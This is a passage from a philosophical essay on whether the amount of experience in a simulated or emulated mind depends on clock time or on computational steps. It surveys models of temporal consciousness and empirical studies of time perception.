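The objection succeeds against anyone who argues from the definition alone, but it doesn't show that durations affect how much experience there is. Turing's definition also leaves out the computer's weight, and nobody thinks a heavier machine would feel more pain. A model can leave something out because it is hard to include or because it is irrelevant, and we have to look beyond the model to find out which. A complete theory could also state exactly how long every step takes and still make the amount of experience depend only on the number of steps.

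Adding time to the theory does not necessarily help the clock-time view either. If correct timing is part of the computing task, as in the work on real-time computing that Campero and colleagues cite, two runs at different speeds might not carry out the same computation, and the argument would fail at the start. But whether the computations differ depends on what counts as correct timing. A closed simulation can run at any speed and still meet a requirement that one process finish before another begins, or take a third as long. Only a requirement about absolute durations, such as finishing within 50 milliseconds by an outside clock, would distinguish the runs.

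### An exchange about two brains

In an online discussion of the working paper, a reader suggested that the argument did not need computation. Given the two identical brains, one twice as fast as the other, the reader said that any plausible theory of consciousness and value should count their pleasures and pains equally. Mogensen replied that his objection applied to any description of mental life as a series of states, computational or not. Such a description can leave out how long each state lasts, but he said it would be a mistake to infer from this that time is irrelevant.

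Mogensen also said that he only wanted to show that one argument for treating the two brains alike is bad, so anyone who treats them alike needs a different reason. He was not trying to show that their experiences differ in value. The reader then asked which observation about consciousness a timeless model fails to explain. Mogensen had nothing more specific in mind than the fact that experience unfolds in time. The reader did not think this fact was important, and the discussion ended there.

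Mogensen's reply only partly succeeds, because the case of the two brains includes durations. The reader seems to rely on a direct intuition that a uniform change of speed makes no difference, and Mogensen's point about incomplete models gives no reason to doubt it. Mogensen acknowledges in a footnote to the working paper that people could make similar arguments using biological minds, but finds such cases harder to imagine and describe.

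Lee describes a fairly simple case. Someone must choose between two sessions of pain, each an hour long and equally intense throughout. Just before one of them, all the neural processing in the person's brain will double in speed, so that the hour will feel like two hours of ordinary pain. Lee thinks common sense favours choosing the ordinary session, but on the clock-time formula both sessions contain the same amount of pain.

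A defender of the formula could reply that people might avoid the faster session for other reasons, even if the amount of pain were the same. The person would have time for twice as many thoughts of dread, and the clock would seem to move slowly. This reply is less convincing if both brains live in closed simulations, where the clock on the wall speeds up along with the faster brain.

### What the view costs

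The clock-time view makes the amount of pain inversely proportional to execution speed. Let m be model time in seconds and r the number of seconds of model time that the computer completes per second of clock time. At a constant speed dt = dm/r, so

A = ∫ I dt = (1/r) ∫ I dm

If experience lasts as long as the process takes, a simulated toothache that causes ten minutes of pain at the speed of an ordinary brain would cause a hundred minutes at a tenth of that speed and 0.6 seconds at a thousand times that speed. An operator could therefore increase or reduce the pain just by changing the processor's speed. Yet the sufferer would go through the same moments at any speed, and in a closed simulation could not detect the change.

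This is not contradictory, since people can be wrong about how long a pain lasted, but some people will find it absurd. An ordinary person who misjudges a pain could have looked at a clock, but a clock inside the simulation wouldn't help the sufferer, because it slows down with them.

Running a computer more slowly may not always prolong the pain. Another reader pointed out that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the delay between operations but leaves the signals travelling as fast as before. If experience occurs only while the signals are moving, the slow run contains the same clock time of pain as the fast one, with longer gaps in between. Mogensen similarly notes that someone who thinks consciousness comes in short bursts might deny that slower runs contain more clock time of experience. However, the amount of pain would then depend on engineering details, since a chip that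 carried out each operation more slowly would prolong the pain, while one that only waited longer between operations would not.

The consequences of speeding a mind up are at least as hard to accept. On the clock-time view, all eighty years of Simone's life contain less than an hour of experience in the fifty-minute run. Kalish asks readers to imagine that someone lifts a headset off their heads, and they remember that they are in an arcade and that their whole life was a game lasting a few minutes. The people around them are unconcerned, since any suffering lasted only a few minutes. Kalish finds it impossible to believe that the life counted for so little. He also could not bring himself to exchange one second of agony for half a second of the same agony stretched over a million subjective years, although the clock-time view implies that the second option is half as bad.

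Kalish acknowledges a weakness in the arcade example. A player who lived through only a few minutes of the game but woke with false memories of decades would feel just as strongly that a whole life had gone by. What people believe afterwards is therefore poor evidence of how much they experienced. A defender of clock time can agree that the fast player really had every experience in the remembered life, but add that each one was extremely short. The agony example is harder to explain away because it doesn't depend on memory in this way.

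Kalish also argues that the clock-time view measures experience in a way that we don't measure other things in the brain. Suppose a brain processes 1,000 molecules of a hormone, spending two milliseconds on each. If we take a snapshot every millisecond and add up the molecules being processed in each, the total is 2,000. If the brain runs at half speed, each molecule appears in four snapshots and the total is 4,000, though the brain has still processed only 1,000 molecules. Adding up the intensity of pain over clock time is like adding up the snapshots, and Kalish asks why experience should be the exception.

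Kalish's alternative is to weight each moment by how fast the mind is working. If E(t) is the level of well-being at clock time t, and T(t) is how far the relevant mental processing has advanced by then, the total is

∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

and not ∫ E(t) dt. In a mind running at a constant speed r, T′ equals r, which cancels the factor of 1/r in the clock-time formula, and every run of Simone's life receives the same total. The idea is that well-being matters because it happens to someone, so we should measure it against the progress of that person's mind. As Kalish reports, Mogensen objected that people might just as well identify themselves with their feelings as with their thoughts, in which case the speed of thought has no obvious claim to be the measure.

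The hormone example shows that adding up levels over clock time is a choice, but it is the right choice for some quantities. A lamp that stays on twice as long at the same brightness gives out twice as much light. If feeling pain is like giving out light, a slow run contains more pain than a fast one. The two runs contain the same amount if feeling pain is like processing a hormone.

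## Whether an experience of change must itself be spread over time

The clock-time formula adds up the intensity of a pain at each moment, as though a long experience were the sum of its moments. Hearing a tune is hard to describe this way. When someone hears three quick notes, do, re and mi, the first two have stopped by the time mi sounds, yet the listener hears mi as following them in a rising phrase. A listener aware only of the present instant would hear each pitch in turn, but no phrase.

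William James concluded in 1890 that the present we experience is a short stretch of time with an earlier and a later end. He called it the specious present, a term he took from E. R. Clay. Barry Dainton, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), estimates that it lasts about half a second, while others allow up to three seconds.

An experience that presents half a second of music need not last half a second. It might last a twentieth of a second, much as a sentence about the Hundred Years War takes a few seconds to read. In a digital mind, the experience's duration and the duration it presents could differ enormously, since slowing the program makes the experience take more clock time but may leave the music it presents unchanged.

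### Three models of hearing a tune

On the cinematic model, a listener has a rapid series of momentary or very brief experiences, none of which presents any change. Philippe Chuard, who defends this model, accepts that we seem to hear one note give way to the next but denies that we really do. Chuard attributes this impression to the order of the experiences, the small differences between neighbouring ones, our memories of earlier ones and our inability to notice tiny jumps.

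Dainton objects that experiences can follow one another without anyone experiencing the succession. If five people beside a tennis court each open their eyes for an instant, one after another, they have five successive views of the game between them, but nobody sees the ball move. Chuard can reply that a single spectator would also remember the earlier views. However, remembering a note is usually much fainter than hearing it, so it is not obvious that momentary experiences and memories together would be like hearing a phrase.

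Simon Prosser and others have tried to improve the snapshot model by proposing that a single snapshot might seem to contain motion. After someone stares at a waterfall, the bank beside it seems to drift upwards without changing position. This suggests that the brain can register movement without comparing an object's earlier and later positions. The proposal works best for vision, and it is less clear what the equivalent would be for a tune.

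The retentional model puts the whole phrase into one brief state. In Edmund Husserl's version, the listener's consciousness at any moment includes a "primal impression" of the current note, "retentions" of the notes just past, and "protentions", or expectations of what is coming. While mi sounds, the listener is still conscious of re, but as having just happened, so the notes don't sound like a chord. Many recent defenders explain how a brief state can do this by treating experience as a kind of representation. A state that represents a stretch of time doesn't have to last as long as that stretch, just as the word "red" doesn't have to be red.

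C. D. Broad proposed a variant in 1923, in which each act of awareness is momentary but takes in a short stretch of the tune itself. Neighbouring acts take in largely the same stretch, so a light that flashes while re is sounding falls within a great many of them. On this view, the listener should see the flash over and over again, which does not happen in ordinary experience.

On the extensional model, hearing the phrase is itself spread over time, and hearing each note is a part of it. William Stern argued for this in 1897 and rejected as dogma the idea that the parts of one experience must all occur at once. Bertrand Russell later explained how such short experiences could join into a stream. Suppose only two notes fit into a specious present. One experience then contains do and re, and the next contains re and mi. Both contain the same hearing of re, so the listener hears re only once.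 Do and mi each share a specious present with re but not with each other. If two notes that each shared a specious present with a third always shared one with each other, a person would still be directly experiencing whatever they heard on waking that morning.

### Phillips's matching principle

Phillips (2014), in *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, defends what he calls a naive view, on which an experience has every temporal property it seems to present. If the note *re* seems to come after *do*, the listener hears *re* after hearing *do*. The view allows for illusions, because the experience has to match only how events appear, which may differ from how they happened.

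Phillips thinks time is special in this respect. Nobody supposes that an experience of a red light is red, but the experience does happen in time. Someone who has just watched a traffic light change from amber to red can easily say which experience came first, whereas it makes no sense to ask which experience was redder. Rejecting the matching principle therefore seems to imply that we are badly mistaken about our own experience.

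Viera (2019) replies in *The Fragmentary Model of Temporal Experience and the Mirroring Constraint* that we may infer the order of our experiences from the order in which events appear to us. Suppose Susan must track two events she cannot see. One device plays a tone for each event, in the right order and with the right interval. Another has two coloured lights, one whose colour shows which event came first and one whose shade shows how long the delay was. Susan gets the same information from either device, and nobody could tell from her behaviour which she was using. The brain might represent time in either way, so our confident answers about the traffic light don't show which one it uses.

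The principle's implications for speed depend on which temporal properties experience presents. Phillips accepts that if we experience an event as lasting two seconds, our experience of it must last two seconds. But he doubts that we experience absolute durations, and applies the principle only to order, simultaneity and relative duration. A uniform slowdown preserves all of these, as in the case of the two brains, one twice as fast as the other. When a digital mind hears do, re and mi on a slow run, only the absolute intervals between the notes are longer. The slow run therefore satisfies Phillips's principle as well as the normal one does, although the principle may at first seem to tie experience to clock time.

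### Taps on the arm

The cutaneous rabbit, a tactile illusion, shows why it matters whether an extended experience is built from its moments. Geldard and Sherrick (1972) gave people fifteen brief taps on the arm: five at the wrist, five about 10 centimetres further up and five about another 10 centimetres up. When the taps were 40 to 60 milliseconds apart, people felt roughly even hops up the arm. They felt the second tap above the wrist, although they would have felt it at the wrist without the later taps.

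Rick Grush, a retentionalist, thinks people do feel the second tap at the wrist but almost immediately forget it, because the brain revises its account of the series. Dainton suggests that experience lags behind the taps, so the brain has time to settle on one account first. Phillips argues that stretches of experience lasting about half a second are more basic than the instants within them, so there is no fact about where the person feels the second tap that is independent of the rest of the stretch. The paper *Experience and Time* objects that such stretches would depend implausibly on the future.

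A slow digital mind makes the objection more vivid. The later taps, further up the arm, begin about 250 milliseconds after the second tap. If the mind runs a thousand times slower, an operator has roughly four minutes of clock time to decide whether to supply them. On Phillips's account, what the mind is feeling during those minutes may depend on what the operator decides. The dependence is the same as in the human case, only over a longer delay, so someone who accepts it for a human brain has no obvious reason to reject it here.

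### Lee's atoms

Lee defends what he calls the atomic view, a relative of the retentional model. An atom is an experience that has no shorter experiences as parts. It takes some time, because the brain process behind it does, but the stages of that process are not experiences. In an atom that presents the note do followed by re, the hearing of do and the hearing of re occur together, although the atom presents do as earlier.

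Lee's main argument concerns how the brain extracts information about time. When a ball crosses someone's field of view, the pattern of light on the retina changes, so at this stage the signals occur in the same order as the events. To detect movement, the brain has to compare earlier signals with later ones. A simple circuit could do this by delaying the signal from one point on the retina and responding only if it coincides with a later signal from a neighbouring point. The response happens at one time, but it indicates that something moved from one place to another. Lee observes that computational models of temporal perception generally assume some recoding of this sort, which gathers information spread over time into a single representation that contains it all at once. He claims that experience arises from the output of this process, and concludes that experience is atomic.

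That claim about the output is the step most open to dispute. The brain may recode some temporal information, but experience may not depend only on the result. Viera rejects the argument and points to models of how the brain times intervals under a second. In these models, a changing pattern of neural activity carries information about elapsed time, as ripples on a lake show how long ago a pebble fell in. An experience based on such a pattern could well be spread over time. Other evidence supports Lee. If experimenters introduce a short delay between a button press and a flash, people may perceive the two as closer together than they were, or in the wrong order. Viera concludes that some temporal experiences match the timing of what they present and others don't. Dainton thinks the button experiment is a problem only for a very strict form of the extensional model, since matching might fail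 at short timescales and hold at longer ones.

### Three notes at a thousandth of the speed

Suppose a digital mind in a closed simulation hears do, re and mi, each lasting a tenth of a second of model time. The phrase takes 0.3 seconds of clock time when the simulation runs at normal speed, and five minutes when it runs a thousand times slower. Dainton (2023), in *Supplement to Temporal Consciousness*, distinguishes the duration of a stimulus, the perceived duration of the event, and the clock time that the experience takes. The table applies these distinctions to the two runs, assuming that the mind hears the same phrase in both and that the brief state on the retentional model takes 20 milliseconds at normal speed.

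| | Normal speed | A thousand times slower |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time the notes take | 0.3 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Length the notes seem to have, by the simulated clock | 0.3 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Clock time of the experience on the retentional model | 0.02 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Clock time of the experience on the extensional model | 0.3 seconds | 5 minutes |

On the cinematic model, the mind loses nothing when the program is slowed. It never directly experienced the succession of notes, and the memories that made it seem to the mind that it had are the same on both runs. The extra clock time goes into longer snapshots, longer intervals between them, or both.

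On the retentional model, the experience of the phrase also survives, provided that the right state is enough for it. Most of the five minutes goes into producing a state that represents all three notes, and that state then lasts 20 seconds. A 20-second experience of a 0.3-second phrase is not contradictory. But Lee says that the stages of the process behind an atom may be too brief to be experiences themselves. In the slow run, a stage that used to take two milliseconds takes two seconds. If only its short clock duration kept it from being an experience, slowing the program might turn one experience into several. Lee could avoid this by saying that a stage is not an experience because it does only part of the necessary processing, which is true at any speed.

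The slow run could lose the phrase altogether only on the extensional model. Whether it would depends on what joins the hearing of do to the hearing of re. Suppose that parts of an experience can belong together only if they fall within half a second by the clock. In the slow run, half a second covers half a millisecond of model time, a tiny fraction of one note. The mind would have one experience after another without experiencing the succession, rather like the people beside the tennis court. It would still say that it had heard a rising phrase. An operator who gradually slowed the program would therefore reach a speed at which the mind stopped hearing tunes but went on sincerely describing them. Chalmers found this kind of error implausible in someone whose neurons were being replaced.

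### Order without the clock

An extensionalist can avoid this result by holding that the specious present lengthens in proportion as processing slows. The half-second figure is an estimate for humans, and neither Dainton nor Phillips derives it from a law that applies to every mind. In the slow run, the specious present would then last a little over eight minutes of clock time and would still contain the whole phrase.

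The model requires the parts of an experience to have some order, but clock time need not determine that order. The order might be causal, since the states involved in hearing *do* help produce those involved in hearing *re*, whether the next state follows after a microsecond or a minute. Or it might belong to an internal time that has its own distances. Lee describes, but does not accept, a version of the extensional model in which each part of an experience has one position in clock time and another in "phenomenal time". A melody could then stretch or shrink in phenomenal time while its clock duration stayed the same. A phrase could also take five minutes by the clock but occupy the same phenomenal time as before, which is the possibility the step view requires.

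The extensional model therefore supports the clock-time view only if the parts of an experience must be ordered and spaced in clock time and this spacing affects the experience. If longer spacing made the phrase sound slower, the two runs would differ in what they are like, and the step view would be false. But the slow mind would then be wrong about something it seems well placed to know, because it judges the tempo to be exactly the same. If longer spacing affected only the amount of experience, this problem would not arise, but the model gives no reason to measure that amount by the clock. The model implies that the slow experience is spread over five minutes, which a step theorist can accept.

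Cinematic and retentional models don't rule out the clock-time view either, because a state that lasts 20 seconds might contain more experience than the same state lasting 20 milliseconds. But these models do undermine one argument for that conclusion, since they imply that we can't infer how long an experience takes from the duration it presents.

### Evidence that perception is discrete

The dispute is partly empirical, since perception might come in separate units rather than continuously. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016), in *Time Slices*, propose a two-stage theory. The brain first analyses a scene unconsciously, almost continuously and in fine temporal detail. When this analysis is complete, a conscious percept appears with all its features at once. One feature is duration, which the brain represents with a quantitative label, as it might represent a colour. A percept could therefore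 present a flash as lasting 50 milliseconds without lasting 50 milliseconds itself.

Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, tested this kind of theory with a display in which a vertical line appears briefly, followed by pairs of lines further and further out on either side. Observers see two streams of lines moving apart. The experimenters can offset any line by shifting its lower half slightly to the left or right of its upper half. If the first line is offset and the later lines are straight, observers see the offset in the stream that follows. If a later line has the opposite offset, the two offsets cancel out.

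When opposite offsets appeared at 0 and 330 milliseconds, observers trying to report the later one did no better than chance. When the later offset came at 490 milliseconds instead, they got its direction right in nearly 73 per cent of trials. With offsets at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, the one at 330 combined with the one at 0 but not with the one at 490, which was only 160 milliseconds away. Closeness in time therefore didn't decide which offsets combined. A window seemed to have opened at the start of the display and closed before the last offset arrived. In a further test the first line appeared without an offset, and observers could report the offsets at 330 and 490 milliseconds separately, which suggests that the window opens with the display and not with the first offset. The window lasted about 450 milliseconds for some observers and was shorter, but at least 290 milliseconds, for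 others.

These results count against the simplest continuous account, in which the brain combines whatever is close enough together. Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, likewise argue that simple sliding windows cannot explain apparent motion. Still, the offset experiments directly show only that people cannot report the offsets separately. People might have briefly experienced the first offset and lost it before they could answer, as Grush supposes for the taps on the arm. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues also leave open how far the finding extends beyond this display, and what would start a window in everyday vision.

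In a follow-up, *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration*, Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2023) shortened the gaps between lines so that more lines appeared in the same time. The length of the window depended on the number of milliseconds, not the number of lines. This doesn't show that clock time itself fixes the window's length, because the experimenters changed the speed of the display, not the speed of the observers' brains. In a brain emulation running a thousand times slower, a 450-millisecond window would presumably last 450 seconds by the clock, because the processing that fills it would slow down too. The study also found that windows grew longer when the display contained extra offsets to process, which is consistent with the window's length depending on how long the brain takes to process the display.

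People also cite the wagon-wheel illusion as evidence for discrete perception. In films, a turning wheel can seem to go backwards because the camera records it in separate frames. Some people occasionally see a real wheel reverse too, even under steady light. The brain may also perceive in frames, or the reversals might come from competition between neurons that respond to opposite directions of motion. When people watch two identical wheels side by side, one can seem to reverse while the other doesn't, which is hard to explain if a single series of frames covers the whole scene.

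Peter White surveyed the evidence for frames in 2018 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concluded that nobody has decisively refuted the idea but that it faces serious problems. The evidence doesn't point to any consistent length for a frame, and perception seems too flexible to fit a fixed one. Defenders also need to say what a frame is, how information passes from one to the next, and what determines where one ends. *Consciousness Without Content*, a review of evidence about conscious experience, mentions studies in which attention samples seven or eight times a second, or roughly every 130 milliseconds, while the windows in the offset experiments lasted two to three times as long. These may be different processes, in which case neither is the frame rate of consciousness as a whole. The case for discrete processing of particular features is therefore much stronger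 than the case for a single sequence of frames, which limits any attempt to use frames as units of experienced time.

### Discrete changes and gaps

Consciousness could continue without gaps even if conscious perception is updated only a few times a second, because each percept could remain until the next replaces it. A departure board at a railway station, for example, may change once a minute, but it shows something throughout the minute. Lee points out that atoms could also overlap in time. The stream would then contain no moment without experience, although it would consist of distinct experiences.

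*On the temporal continuity of human consciousness* describes Galen Strawson's view that consciousness comes in pulses with a moment of complete unconsciousness between them, and that we mistake the similarity of neighbouring pulses for an unbroken process. We probably cannot settle by introspection whether he is right. Daniel Dennett notes that we fail to notice the blind spot in each eye because the brain has no information from that region, which is different from having information that something is missing. A gap in consciousness could go unnoticed for the same reason.

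The offset experiments don't settle the question either. They measure how long the brain combines features, not how long the resulting percept lasts. A 450-millisecond window might end in a percept that lasts another 450 milliseconds or one that lasts only 50. Only the shorter percept would leave a gap, and then only if no other experience filled the remaining time.

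## The view that experience has no built-in length

The step view and the clock-time view both assume that one experience can contain more than another because it lasts longer, but they disagree about how to measure that length. Lee argues that no such length is part of how an experience feels. A headache can last an hour by the clock and seem long in retrospect, but on his view it has no further length that is part of how it felt.

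Lee calls the property he rejects "phenomenal duration" and gives it four features. It would be part of what an experience is like. It would belong to whole stretches of consciousness, such as five minutes of pain. It would provide at least a rough metric, so that one stretch could be twice as long as another. It would also concern how long the experience feels to the person having it. Clock time provides a metric but, according to Lee, is not part of what an experience is like. The impression that a headache went on for ages is a feeling about length, but it belongs to a later experience, not to the headache.

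### Quickly and Slowly

Lee accepts that time could pass at different rates for different minds. He imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly. A one-second tone sounds to Slowly the way a two-second tone sounds to Quickly, and the same goes for every duration and rate of change that both can perceive. The names describe how fast events seem to go. The world seems slower to Slowly, perhaps because the brain processes Slowly uses to track time run faster. A sped-up emulation watching the world through a camera therefore resembles Slowly. Neither person need be misperceiving anything, since each perceives the world in their normal way.

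Anyone who believes in phenomenal duration can easily explain the difference by saying that each second of clock time contains twice as much phenomenal time for Slowly as for Quickly. Phenomenal duration would also justify a common preference in Lee's example of two sessions of pain that each last an hour, one with the brain running at double speed. People prefer the slower session, and the faster one would be worse because it contained two hours' worth of felt pain. Lee thinks this is the natural explanation, but he offers three arguments against it.

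### Illusions that don't spread

Illusions of duration don't seem to stretch or shrink everything in consciousness together, as they would if it had a single metric. The usual example is the oddball effect, in which an unexpected item in a series of identical ones seems to last longer than it does. Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, describes an experiment in which black circles appeared for 1,050 milliseconds each. A red circle among them seemed to last just as long when it appeared for only about 800 milliseconds.

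If the viewer's whole experience had stretched in that ratio, a light flickering ten times a second beside the red circle should have seemed to flicker fewer than eight times a second. *The Effect of Predictability on Subjective Duration* (Pariyadath and Eagleman, 2007) tested a prediction of this kind by presenting a sound or a flickering light together with an unexpected visual item. Neither the pitch of the sound nor the rate of the flicker seemed to change. The unexpected item was visual, though Lee describes it as a sound, so the illusion did not spread to the flicker even though both were seen. The result for pitch is weaker evidence, because people don't hear a pitch as a number of vibrations per second. *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* (Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman, 2007) also concluded, from a free-fall experiment, that subjective time has separable components.

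A defender of phenomenal duration could propose a separate metric for each sense, or for each aspect of a sense. Lee replies that the defender would then have to say how many independently stretchable streams a person has. *The perceived duration of expected events* also notes that the cause of the oddball effect is unclear. Phillips points out that the experiences of the repeated circles may have shrunk, rather than the experience of the red one expanding.

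The argument has less force for a digital mind. It shows that one timing mechanism in a human brain can go wrong while the others work normally. When an operator speeds up an emulation, every timing mechanism in it speeds up by the same factor. Illusions that affect only some of these mechanisms are therefore no evidence about whether the sped-up emulation's experience has an overall length.

### Atoms and dated letters

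Lee's second argument relies on his atomic view, on which the stream of consciousness is a series of experiences that have no shorter experiences as parts. A single one of these atoms can present a tone as lasting half a second, and this can feel different to Quickly and to Slowly. But five minutes of experience is many atoms, each presenting its own short stretch of time, and these presented durations don't measure the length of the whole series.

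Different atoms may present the same events in different orders. One may present a flash as coming before a click, and a moment later another may present the click as coming first, because the brain has revised its estimate. There would then be no single order in which the person experienced the two events, and so no single subjective timeline whose length anyone could measure.

Dennett and Kinsbourne's *Time and the Observer* (1992) draws a closely related distinction between the time at which the brain represents an event and the time at which it represents the event as happening. It illustrates this with the slow mail of the British Empire. In January 1815, British soldiers died at the Battle of New Orleans fifteen days after negotiators in Belgium signed a truce. If news of the battle reached the British commander in Calcutta on day 35 and news of the truce on day 40, he would still know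 that the truce came first, because the letters were dated. Likewise, the brain could register event B before event A but represent A as coming first, without having to replay the events in the right order for an inner audience.

Timing still matters in two ways. Detecting motion depends on which signal arrives first, and the brain has to represent an event soon enough to act on it. Within those limits, Dennett and Kinsbourne think the timing of brain events doesn't fix the timing of experience. They also deny that any one sequence is the definitive stream of consciousness. This goes further than Lee, who accepts that there is such a stream but denies that it has a felt length.

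All this makes it harder to infer the length of an experience from the length of the process behind it, whether measured in milliseconds or in computational steps. But Lee's argument depends on the case for atoms, which he sketches briefly in this paper. An extensionalist can reject atoms and still accept phenomenal time.

### Why information is only a clue

Someone who accepts atoms might still try to derive an overall length from them, by counting them or adding up their information. Slow-motion film suggests the idea because it shows more detail per second of the original action. Lee lists several possible meanings of "information": how improbable the perceived scene was, how many yes-or-no questions it would take to describe it, how finely the senses distinguish places and times, and how many noticeable events occurred.

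He objects that these quantities are at best clues the brain uses to work out how much time has passed. Similarly, someone who knows how fast a candle burns can use the melted wax to measure an hour, but the wax is not the hour itself. Information flow isn't sufficient for feeling that time has passed, because a creature with rich experiences but no mechanism for tracking time would take in plenty of information without any sense of duration. It isn't necessary either, because another creature might track time with a dedicated circuit that ignored how much information was coming in.

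Everyday cases support him. Hearing distinguishes moments much more finely than sight, but time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in what we hear than in what we see. Closing your eyes cuts off a huge amount of information but doesn't make time seem to go faster.

There is experimental evidence that people use such clues. *How Long Depends on How Fast* (Herbst, Javadi and colleagues, 2013) starts from earlier findings that a changing stimulus seems to last longer than it does, which suggests that people judge duration by the number of changes. This fits Lee's account, because a clue can mislead. It also fits the view that the changes make up the felt duration, since that view predicts the same judgments.

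The objection applies to any measure, including a count of atoms or computational steps, but only if the measure is supposed to capture *felt* length. Lee himself says that information flow may be an interesting way to measure how much experience somebody has.

### How long it seemed afterwards

In place of phenomenal duration, Lee proposes retrospective apparent duration, which is roughly how long an experience seems in retrospect to have lasted. After five minutes of pain, the pain may seem to have lasted longer to Slowly than to Quickly, even if neither is mistaken. The impression is real, but the length it gives the pain depends on the pain's relation to something else, much as being famous depends on what other people think.

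This leads to a conclusion that Lee himself finds paradoxical. Suppose Quickly and Slowly each have five minutes of pain by the clock, at the same constant intensity, and the two pains feel the same at every moment. If a stretch of experience has no felt qualities beyond those of its moments, then nothing intrinsic to the two pains distinguishes them. Slowly may have more thoughts during the five minutes and may be more dismayed at how long they are taking, but these thoughts and this dismay are mental states separate from the pain.

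Lee uses the example of a film to argue that neither Quickly nor Slowly feels, at a given moment, the rate at which experience flows. Quickly watches the film at normal speed in two hours, and Slowly watches it at double speed in one. (Lee's draft has them the other way round, which doesn't fit his definition.) Their experiences could match exactly from scene to scene, even though Slowly finishes in half the time. This is Lee's reply to the objection that their pains differ at each moment because time feels slower to Slowly throughout.

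The reasoning also applies to a five-minute pain and a fifteen-minute pain of the same intensity in one ordinary person. We can pair off their moments as we can those of Mogensen's one-second and two-second pains, so if clock time makes no difference to how a pain feels, the two pains don't differ intrinsically in how they feel. Lee takes this to show how much we lose by giving up phenomenal duration.

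### The costs Lee accepts

Lee admits that his view conflicts with common sense in three ways. If someone offered to alter your memory right after a painful operation so that the pain seemed to have been brief, you would hardly think this made the operation less bad. He compares this to anaesthetics that are said to stop patients from remembering pain but not from feeling it. Letting later impressions determine how much pain there was seems as wrong as letting them determine whether there was any.

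Retrospective impressions are also unstable. A pain may seem endless a second after it stops and fairly short ten minutes later, and someone completely disoriented by the pain may have no idea how long it lasted. So a pain can have several retrospective durations or none.

Lee accepts both consequences. He used to think they refuted the view, but now thinks that nothing we observe in our own experience contradicts it. We notice the pain, and later we notice an impression of its length. He says that the pain's also having an intrinsic felt length is a natural theory about these observations, not something we observe. This is a fair reply about introspection, but it is less satisfying in the case of the operation, where the objection was that the patient had a long pain whatever they later noticed.

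His third difficulty is that if Quickly and Slowly have different impressions and both are accurate, the pains must have some feature that the impressions accurately represent. Lee has a better answer to this one. The same puzzle arises when the two watch a ball roll across a table, and nobody thinks the ball's journey has phenomenal duration. He suggests that in both cases the impression concerns a relation between the event's clock duration and the speed of something in the observer, such as the neural processes that keep time.

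Nearly every theory of what makes a life go well counts more pain as worse than less. If felt length doesn't exist and later impressions don't make a pain worse, many ordinary preferences between long and short pains may have no good basis. Lee suggests that people may have to revise these preferences, but leaves the matter for further work.

### When thought outpaces events

Accident survivors often say that time slowed down. Arstila and Phillips's theory that people sense the speed of events relative to their own thoughts explains such reports without assuming that the experience itself was stretched. Arstila (2012), in *Time slows down during accidents*, cites two surveys of survivors by Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti. In the first, 75 per cent of 85 people reported that time had slowed and 68 per cent that their thoughts had speeded up. In the second, the figures were 72 and 61 per cent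 of 101 people.

Phillips discusses a climber whose one-second fall seems to last, say, ten seconds. It would be odd if her experience of falling really lasted that long, since she might be unconscious after one second. He proposes that she is aware of the fall only in relation to the thoughts, images and memories that occur during it. The experience lasts one second, but she has an unusual number of thoughts in that time.

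This would explain why survivors say both that the world slowed down and that their minds sped up. If they had only perceived a slow world, it's not clear why they would also call their thoughts fast. According to Phillips, people have a rough idea of how much they normally think, and how much normally happens around them, in a second. The world was slow if they judge the time by how much they thought, and their minds were fast if they judge it by how much happened around them. He adds that faster thinking would help someone running away from a tiger, whereas the illusion that the tiger was slow would not.

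The evidence consists of memories of rare and frightening events, so it can't show whether time felt slow during the events or only in retrospect. Arstila also warns against taking the most extreme reports literally. Lee objects that a flurry of thoughts won't make time feel slow unless the brain uses the amount of thinking to track time. But Arstila and Phillips both explain the slowness as a change in the relation between thoughts and events, which doesn't require experience to have an intrinsic felt length.

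Phillips accepts that if everything on another planet, including brains, happened twice as fast as on Earth, a person there and his counterpart here would have exactly the same awareness of duration. In a footnote, he credits Lee with warning that a gradual speed-up in someone who stays conscious needs more careful thought. That person might compare the new pace with memories of the old one, although a mind in a closed simulation would still notice no difference.

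### How much longer a fast mind's experience is

The upload watching the mug fall through a camera would be an extreme version of Slowly. It would think much faster than events unfolded, judge that the mug was barely moving, and perhaps later remember a wait of nearly seven minutes. Lee can accept all of this, and also that the fall took 0.4 seconds and the program completed some number of steps. But if somebody wants a measure of the experience itself, and asks how many times longer the fall felt to the upload than it would have felt to the original person, Lee's view implies that there is no answer.

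If the same upload lived in a closed simulation, it would not even judge events to be slow. Lee (2017), in *Explaining away temporal flow*, discusses Prosser's example of a "Slow Earth", where a person's twin has the same functional organisation but runs more slowly. According to Prosser, the twin's experiences of duration feel the same as the original's, and Lee accepts that such experiences depend on functional organisation. He therefore agrees with step theorists that slowing everything down together leaves the feel of duration unchanged. But he denies that two runs that feel the same therefore contain equal amounts of felt time, because he thinks there are no such amounts.

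A step theorist could reply by no longer claiming that the amount of experience is felt. Suppose that each atom of experience lasts a tenth of a second and that the next begins as it ends. Five minutes of pain then contain 3,000 atoms and fifteen minutes contain 9,000, so they can't be paired one to one. Lee blocks this reply by supposing that atoms overlap in a continuous series, which allows the stretching to work as before. That may be true of brains, but a program goes through a finite number of steps. If its experience changes only when its computational state does, it has only finitely many different experiences to count. Running it at half speed would leave that number the same, as the step view requires.

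People would avoid the session with the faster brain because they expect it to feel longer, so their preference doesn't support this reply, which relies on a count that nobody feels. Mogensen raises a further problem for counting separate experiences. A mind whose consciousness was continuous might have only one experience between waking and falling asleep, in which case eight hours of pain would count for no more than one second of it. A step theorist could say that digital minds are never continuous in this way, but would then have no common measure for comparing digital minds with continuous ones.

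Lee's own answer about the rolling ball suggests another reply. If an event lasts *T* seconds and the observer's timekeeper ticks *r* times a second, its duration relative to that timekeeper is

D = rT

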